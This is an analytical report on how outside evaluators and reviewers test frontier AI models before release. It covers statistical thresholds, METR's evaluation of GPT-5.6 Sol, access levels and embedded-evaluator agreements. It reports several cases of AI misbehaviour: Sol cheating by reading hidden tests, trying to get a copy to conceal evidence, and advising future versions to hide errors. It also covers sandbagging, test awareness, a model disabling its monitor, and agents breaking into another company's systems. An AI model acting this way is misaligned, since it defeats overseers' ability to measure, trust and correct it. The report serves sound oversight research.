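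In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine the assumptions behind a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. One is that the testers managed to bring out what the model can do. They think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, provided testers get more access than users do, such as a version without safety training that they can train further. They see no current way to justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, partly because the model could deliberately do badly on a test. The claim also assumes that the developer has thought of all the relevant routes to harm, and that a model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous ones either. They would have developers publish and defend these assumptions, and have outside experts review them.

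Statistics can help a little with harms that nobody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a type of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound holds no matter when testing stops, but only for sessions like those tested, so it is little help in predicting failures with a new kind of user.

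### Choosing the threshold and the confidence

A threshold needs a justification, or the developer can pick one that its results will meet. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which presents a protocol for AI evaluation, reports that its method wrongly admitted none of 20 components in a test. This puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of wrongful admission, and the verdict was "safety confirmed" because the tolerance was 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would not have passed. The protocol fixed the tolerance beforehand, but whether 20% is acceptable depends on the harm an error would cause.

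A reasonable threshold for an AI model depends on how many people will have access, how much damage one success could do, and whether users can retry until something works. A 1% success rate could be tolerable for a minor nuisance but far too high for an attack on a hospital's network.

The required confidence should depend on how much harm would come from accepting a false claim and from rejecting a true one. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* gives the example of toxicologists who test whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in animals. If they demand very strong evidence before they report an effect, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. An evaluator needs to set the required confidence as a number before testing starts, unlike a judge applying *Daubert*'s error-rate factor.

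Kaur derives one from the costs. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of holding back an acceptable one, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model makes sense if the odds after the test are no higher than 1/*L*. If an acceptable model would almost never succeed at the task, a clean run multiplies the odds by about *α*, the chance that a model at the threshold would pass. The largest error the evaluator should permit is therefore

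*α* = 1 / (*L* × *O*)

The table shows what this means for a threshold of 1%.

| A wrong release costs | Clean trials if the odds of danger are even | Clean trials if the odds are 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as much as a wrong refusal | 299 (95% confidence) | 69 (50%) |
| 100 times | 459 (99%) | 230 (90%) |
| 1,000 times | 688 (99.9%) | 459 (99%) |
| 10,000 times | 917 (99.99%) | 688 (99.9%) |

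The conventional 95% is thus right only in some cases, such as when the odds are even and a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal. It is much too lax for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, unless there was already good reason to think the model harmless. Making the allowed chance of error ten times smaller adds only about 229 trials, whereas making the threshold ten times lower requires ten times as many trials.

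An evaluator needs more trials if an acceptable model would sometimes succeed. Kaur calculates that, with even odds and a cost ratio of 100, telling a success rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 915 trials without a success, compared with 459 if an acceptable model would never succeed. Few models with a 0.5% rate would get through 915 trials without a success, so the evaluator should use a larger test that allows some successes. UK AISI likewise thinks that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as a model's results approach the threshold.

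If the budget runs out before the results settle the question, the evaluator can report them as inconclusive rather than declare the model safe or dangerous. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision-support systems before deployment, has an "inconclusive" verdict for results whose margin of error includes the threshold. The developer could then run more trials or release the model to fewer people.

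The cost ratio and the starting odds are judgements, and developers and reviewers will often disagree about them. A developer that puts the odds of danger at 1 to 10 instead of even can ask for 230 trials instead of 459 without changing anything else. The developer therefore shouldn't choose these two numbers alone, and the reviewer should write them down, with reasons, before the first trial.

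## Testing by outside evaluators before release

A reviewer can set the threshold and the permitted error before testing begins, but the results still depend on who runs the test. For important releases, leading AI developers often give third-party evaluators early access to the model. These evaluators can bring their own tasks, do their own elicitation and score the answers themselves. How well they can test the developer's claim depends on the job they took on, the version of the model they got and the time they had.

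### Three jobs for an outside evaluator

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, divides outside assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own assessment by reviewing the evidence or rerunning tests. To rerun a test, the evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Evaluators rarely repeat every test. They usually pick results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. A rerun can expose a programming error, a biased scoring method or a score that changes when someone rewords the prompt slightly. It is less useful when the task was badly chosen, because the evaluator will get the same misleading result as the developer.

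In a robustness assessment, the evaluator tests the same claim with different methods. METR uses its own collection of tasks, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals the developer didn't intend. Robustness assessments also include attempts to break a model's safeguards. If two teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, a single flawed test is unlikely to explain it. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality, and that few people combine testing skills with deep knowledge of a subject.

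Supplementation means outsiders add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that never refused, then judged how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Supplementation can improve the developer's evidence, but it isn't vetting if the developer designs the exercise and draws the conclusions.

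The forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, while a model near one might also benefit from independent tests. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model seems to be to a threshold. If those tests missed an ability, a model that needed independent tests would get only targeted confirmation.

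### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol, from contract to system card

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that was mainly a robustness assessment. METR tested how well the model handled software and research tasks, and whether it could fully automate AI research. The result bears on the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR focused on what the model could do rather than whether it would misbehave, because it considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

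METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, though METR's contract may differ in detail. The excerpts allow evaluators to use their findings for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve any publication in writing. Outputs from an unreleased model, and anything the evaluator discovers with it, count as OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt lifts these limits for results from a version that is already public.

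METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Developers have secrets to protect, but a narrower clause could let them remove specific secrets and still leave the evaluator free to publish its conclusion.

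OpenAI supplied the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR queried both through an API, an interface to models running on OpenAI's computers. It could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI also provided updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software. METR doesn't state in its post how long the testing took, which makes it harder to judge how thoroughly it searched for abilities.

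METR then started its usual software test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The main result is the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can keep running.

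METR doesn't describe any reply from OpenAI on the substance of its findings. OpenAI responded more fully to a different group of outside reviewers in 2025, when it asked them to review how it had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. They looked at OpenAI's attempts to make the model more dangerous through extra training, which few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat. OpenAI changed its process after the review, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. Other developers could easily copy this practice.

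OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which followed on 9 July, states that Sol and two smaller models fall short of the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a stronger claim than METR's conclusion that Sol isn't at Critical, a higher level. METR's conclusion would still be right if Sol were above High but below Critical.

The card also has sections on tests by Apollo and UK AISI. UK AISI looked at alignment, safeguards and how well people can monitor the model. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed cyber tests by the company Irregular and by the American and British governments' testing bodies. Readers can learn from such a list who took part, but not which version the evaluators tested, for how long, or which claim they checked.

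### Three scores for one model

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

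| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

How METR counts cheating can determine whether a task falls within a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly four times, failing three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if it discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if it counts cheating as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

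If this happens on many of the longest tasks, the success rate may never fall to one half within the range of the test. METR then has to extrapolate the horizon, and it considers 270 hours well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

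How evaluators should score cheating depends on the claim being tested. Cheating should count as failure when the claim is about reliability, because a customer who wants reliable software gets little from a program that found the answer key. But when the claim is that a model lacks a capability, this rule favours the developer, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success would be wrong too, since nobody saw an honest solution. A careful evaluator would fix the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might recover some of the missing data.

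Finding a way to read hidden tests takes some of the skills of a hacker, so a cheating attempt that counts as a failure at programming may still matter for a claim about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

A developer scoring its own model could choose the estimate that suited it, citing 11.3 hours to claim that Sol is below a danger threshold or 270 hours to make it look impressive in an advertisement. METR, which had no product to launch, published all three estimates and concluded that none was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Readers who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate might have thought they knew roughly how capable the model was.

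Earlier results had been easier to use. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. GPT-5.4's horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from cheating.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. The conclusion is probably right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements. The trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump, which a pre-release test should be able to detect.

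### OpenAI's rules for a valid test

A month earlier, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had asked evaluators to say what kind of claim they are testing and to choose a harness to suit that claim.

To find out what a model can do, outside evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user might reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should try the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary the safeguards are meant to stop.

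OpenAI supports this with results from cybersecurity tests. As with Astra's puzzle games, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness condensed long histories. In a UK AISI test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at that budget. OpenAI says such a result should be described as a lower bound on the model's ability. This is the right standard for any claim that a model lacks a capability, including OpenAI's own claims.

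The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If attempts are independent, this is

expected cost = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $50 per attempt costs $2,500 per success on average. Many criminals could afford that, so a 2% success rate may be less reassuring than it looks.

Evaluators should then check for five problems. A model can score too high because it cheats or has already seen the answers. It can score too low because it refuses, deliberately does badly (sandbagging), or is given an impossible task. Faulty tasks can also raise a score by exposing a shortcut.

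Most of this is good advice, and it applies equally to developers' own tests. OpenAI also commits to giving evaluators some help, such as guidance on getting the best performance from its models and access to reasoning traces where they need them. It wants evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, since many users will work with the model that way. This is a sensible minimum, though evaluators who only follow the developer's guidance may miss the same things the developer missed.

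The playbook requires much less of developers than of evaluators. It sets no minimum testing period, doesn't specify who should be free to publish, and doesn't require results before the release decision. It also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model tends to misbehave.

### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator can follow all of these rules and still lack the access it needs to check a claim. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, AL1 to AL3, that cover access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The table shows where the main kinds of model access fall among these levels and which questions they help to answer.

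| Access | Level | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with the safeguards on | AL1 | How does the product respond to ordinary users and simple attacks? |
| Versions without safety training or filters | AL1 | Does the model have an ability that refusals would hide? |
| Raw reasoning traces | AL1 | Did the model fail because it couldn't do the task, refused or held back? |
| Probabilities of possible outputs | AL2 | How likely is a rare answer? |
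| Extra training on the evaluator's own data | AL2 | Could someone bring out an ability by training the model further? |
| Internal activations and gradients | AL3 | Do the model's internal workings point to an ability that its answers don't reveal? |

An evaluator who can only query a model can check a claim about the finished product but will struggle to check a claim that the model lacks a capability, since a refusal can look like an inability. Reasoning traces help when a model attempts a task and fails, because they may show that it had a workable plan but failed because a tool was broken.

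Access to a model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model answers immediately, an evaluator with access to the probabilities can read the figure from a single query. This shortcut doesn't work for a cyberattack whose success depends on choices made over hundreds of steps.

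Extra training is especially relevant if customers will be able to train the model themselves. It can also reveal abilities that skilled prompting doesn't bring out. Access to the model's internals allows the deepest testing, and researchers have used it on open models to find harmful behaviour that ordinary queries did not reveal. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed commercial model.

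The information that comes with the model also matters. At AL1, the developer supplies basics such as the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), a list of safeguards, and claims about its own test results. At AL2, the developer also describes in detail how it ran those tests. At AL3, evaluators get the full reports and transcripts, so they can check whether the developer's published results match its records.

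Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. As far as METR's post shows, its model access to Sol fell within AL1, although Sol was OpenAI's new flagship and OpenAI treated it as High in both cyber and biological risk. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. However, they worked from public information, and some evaluators may have had more access than anyone has announced.

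Not everyone uses the labels in the same way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but puts raw reasoning traces and system prompts in AL2. An evaluation report should therefore list what the evaluator received instead of giving only a level.

### The security risks of wider access

Developers have reasons to be careful about granting access. In a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues rated how far each type of access could contribute to different security problems. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the report.

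Even simple queries carry a medium risk of theft, because someone can train a copy of a model on a large number of its answers. Read access to a model's internals carries a high risk of both theft and accidental exposure. The ability to change those internals is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safety controls or plant a hidden weakness that affects every later user. Test results also need protection, because attackers may learn from a leaked report which safeguards failed.

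In one example from Hurel and colleagues' report, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other examples concern ordinary cybercrime or leaks by contractors, and Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. The report illustrates how giving evaluators access could lead to a leak but doesn't establish how often this happens.

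The recommended controls would limit most of these risks without keeping evaluators out:

- To prevent theft, developers can keep the model on their own protected servers, block exports and log every session.
- To protect accounts, they can require hardware security keys and make access expire automatically when the evaluation ends.
- To prevent leaks, both sides can agree on how to store transcripts and whom to tell if something goes wrong.
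- For dangerous findings, the contract can require evaluators to inform the developer within a set number of hours and protect researchers who act in good faith.

An evaluator can study a model's internals without holding a copy, for example through a restricted interface or by working at the developer's offices, as embedded evaluators do. The security risks therefore justify controlling access more than they justify narrowing it. But controls take staff time to set up, and losing two days to login problems would seriously disrupt a one-week evaluation.

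### Government testers

Governments can bring experts and secret information that private evaluators don't have. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to MeriTalk, CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

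By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not been released. Developers often give it versions with weakened or no safeguards. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part. This is an advantage in checking claims about weapons, since a private evaluator may not be allowed to know which answers are dangerous.

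The British counterpart, UK AISI, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Both bodies have also had unusually good access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two bodies several versions of their filters and told them how the safeguards worked and what weaknesses the companies already knew about.

It is hard to tell from these totals how much checking took place. NIST's figure doesn't separate tests before release from tests afterwards, and neither total shows how long the testers had or how often a developer changed its plans. CAISI also concentrates on national security, and a classified test of a model's hacking skills won't show a hospital whether the model summarises patient records accurately.

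### Where outside tests fall short

Lack of time is often the most obvious problem. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. METR had 10 business days with the newer Claude Opus 5.5, half the recommended minimum.

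Evaluators with a week can run the tests they already have and will probably notice obvious dangers. They usually can't design new tasks, build a better harness or repeat runs that went wrong. A surprise like Sol's cheating takes extra time, because someone has to read the transcripts, repair the tasks and start again. More documents help only if evaluators have time to read them, but access to output probabilities can make up for some of the lost time because it lets evaluators reach firm conclusions from fewer runs.

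If the testing period is longer, the developer may still be changing the model when testing begins. An evaluator who starts 20 business days before the release may therefore produce results for a version that nobody will use. METR received the final version of Sol, whereas OpenAI gave the evaluators of GPT-5 early versions. Evaluators could use an early version to prepare and debug their tests, then repeat the most important ones on the final version. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the evaluators would have to test the final version more fully, and the developer would have to allow time for that before the launch.

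Evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. In an earlier engagement, OpenAI told METR that the evaluator's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but an evaluator who can't see those results has to take it on trust. In Sol's case, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports obvious misbehaviour might also catch something worse. But it could assess only the incidents OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share.

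Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently from how they would with real users. Apollo looked for this in GPT-5.5 by giving the model a reason to do badly. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost everything correctly, but showed signs of recognising the test in about half of the cases. The correct answers are evidence against deliberate underperformance in this test, but the signs of recognition make good behaviour during testing weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

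METR saw signs of the same awareness in Sol. It warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR believes evaluators can't tell which from a conventional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

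## Outside review of the developer's own evidence

A developer holds much of the evidence that an outside test cannot produce, including training records, transcripts of its staff using the model, alerts from its monitoring software, and employees' recollections of what went wrong. Outsiders can review this evidence alongside their own tests or instead of running them.

OpenAI describes the outside testing it commissions as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to arrive at a claim about the model. A reviewer instead starts with a claim the developer has already made. Suppose a developer writes that its monitoring software found no attempt at sabotage in three months of internal use. The reviewer first checks the records behind this statement to see how many sessions the software covered, how many alerts it raised, and who dismissed them and why. Then the reviewer looks for missing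 evidence. One team's sessions may never have gone through the software, for example, or nobody may have checked whether it could recognise sabotage. Finally, the reviewer says how much of the claim the evidence supports. If the software covered 60% of sessions, the developer can make the claim only about those.

A new test cannot settle a claim about the past, so reviewers have to rely on records. The developer made those records and usually decides which of them to show, so a review depends more on the developer's honesty than a test does.

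### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would covertly work against the people in charge of it. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on this non-public evidence, so that readers would know what they could not check. METR did not expect its methods to work if a developer tried to game the review.

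METR reviewed another sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Two months later, METR (2026) published a critical review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which sets out how much danger the company thinks its models pose. The section was about the possibility that AI systems could take over AI research or greatly speed it up. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion.

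Part of the trouble was that little of the evidence was public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the models. Anthropic's report only summarised the survey results. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR also had no specific redactions to comment on. Readers may never notice what a summary omits, so they are less likely to ask about it than about a visible redaction.

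METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research, in which it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. If all 20 respondents to a survey said that a model couldn't replace a colleague, up to about 14% of similar employees could still disagree, by the formula for a clean run in the section on statistics. Even if the whole company answered unanimously, the survey would show only what the staff believed.

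METR also objected that the argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. A standard formula shows how this could happen:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*a*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI helps with and *a* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. A developer could therefore show that its model cannot replace its researchers and still be working several times faster than before.

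Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right, but nobody should have relied on it until the company had better evidence, such as a record of how long comparable projects took before and after staff began using a new model. The review also came out in May, which may have been too late to affect decisions that depended on the February report.

Anthropic has since asked SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August 2026 risk report. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. The new review would be a useful check on claims like the one about Opus 5.5 and novel weapons, where most of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. However, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

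In February and March 2026, METR also reviewed several developers at once, assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies removed information that was important to METR's conclusions. Every review could include such a statement without revealing any of the developer's secrets.

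### How much confidence does a review deserve?

Outside reviewers of a claim may have read only a summary or spent months with the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell the difference.

At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside evaluators already do. They have to trust much of the information the company gives them. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, auditors have deeper access and rely progressively less on what the company tells them. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. That would make it strong enough to support an agreement between countries that don't trust one another.

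METR's 2025 review would rank near the bottom of this scale, given what METR said about a developer that tried to game it. An outside team that works inside the company can do better because it can compare what people say with the company's records. But employee-level access doesn't put a review at the top of the scale, since companies can also mislead their own employees.

AAL-1 might be enough when little depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model isn't covertly working against its developer, a reviewer has to consider that both the model and the developer might be hiding information.

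### Why testing the final version may come too late

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to examine a model well before it is finished. Until recently, they often received only the final checkpoint, the last version of the model saved during training, shortly before its public release. The paper gives three reasons why this is not enough.

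Some of the worst risks can arise while the developer is using the model internally, long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the model as on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert. A model that recognises when it is being tested may also behave well only then, as METR and Apollo suspected of recent OpenAI models.

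Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo says that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since an evaluator who arrives shortly before a release cannot prevent something that happened months earlier.

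Apollo Research had earlier proposed a remedy, the training-run assessment. The assessor examines intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. Suppose a model often disables its monitor halfway through training but never does so in the final tests. Those tests alone can't show whether the model stopped doing this or learned to hide it. An assessor could see from the training records when the behaviour disappeared and what the developer had changed just before. It would be reassuring if the developer had fixed a task that rewarded the behaviour. But if the developer had penalised the model whenever the monitor caught it, the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

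Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it made this case, so it stood to gain from the conclusion. Its argument also applies only to claims about what a model tends to do and how a company controls it. Checking claims about safeguards still requires testing the final model, so a developer would need both kinds of check.

### Four claims and what would refute them

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders should organise their work around the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo borrowed many of the principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

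Under this design, the assessors finish a visit by giving a verdict on each claim or explaining why they couldn't reach one, so nobody can call the visit a success merely because it took place.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the approach to subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue developing advanced AI. Apollo is now assessing versions of these claims at OpenAI. The claims in the table are Apollo's. The evidence against them is inferred from their wording, so Apollo may decide on different criteria.

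| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training records in which the model got a higher reward for evading or disabling a control than for behaving honestly |
| Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Repeated attempts at subversion in realistic tests, after assessors have ruled out confusion or faulty instructions |
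| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's logs |
| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Known examples that assessors plant and the monitors miss, or subversive acts that leave no trace in the model's written reasoning |

The third claim is the easiest to refute and one of the hardest to support. If a model makes *k* independent attempts, the monitors cover a share *c* of its sessions, and they catch an attempt in a covered session with probability *s*, the chance that they miss every attempt is

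(1 − *c* × *s*)ᵏ

With 80% coverage and a 50% chance of detection, three attempts would all go unnoticed about 22% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because a model that has found one gap in the monitoring can use it every time. The evidence for the third claim is therefore only as good as the evidence for the fourth, and it would be wise for an assessor to test the monitors before treating a lack of alerts as evidence.

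OpenAI and Apollo also need to agree on a definition of subversion before they read the records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Hiding an error from a user may not count as undermining a control mechanism, but instructing a future version to do so comes closer. If they decided this after reading the records, OpenAI would have an obvious reason to prefer the narrower definition.

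In October, Apollo's fourth claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In the November agreement, the question became whether it would be "detectable". The October wording is more useful for a decision about safety, because reasoning in a transcript that no monitor reads is detectable but goes undetected.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced its first agreement, with METR, on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

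Apollo Research's agreement is the most detailed of OpenAI's four, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the agreement's scope. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's publication terms and parts of OpenAI's announcement. For Anthropic's agreement, the table combines the Reuters report with *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

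| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Reuters reported no end date | Four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, training records with rewards and available reasoning, monitoring systems |
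| What the company keeps back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI considers infeasible or insecure to share, or that it wants to protect as intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
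| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims |

Neither OpenAI nor Apollo may suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo for that reason. These terms are a clear improvement on the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required OpenAI's written approval for any publication.

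The agreements differ most in scope. METR can investigate any problem it finds at Anthropic, while Apollo has to stay within four claims. Apollo's arrangement should produce clearer verdicts, but METR's is more likely to uncover something nobody thought to make a claim about. METR should also be able to look directly at evidence such as the staff survey it criticised in May, instead of reading Anthropic's summary.

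Anthropic's exclusions could still hinder an assessment. To judge whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, an assessor may need to know whether the model's architecture lets it reason at length without writing anything down. If METR lacked this information, it could say so in its report. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work.

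Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier, currently including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The third tier has similar publication rights and employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator with this much access. A statement that an outsider has reviewed Anthropic's evidence could therefore refer to very different kinds of review.

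OpenAI's other three agreements vary just as much. METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR would set its own priorities within that run and has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

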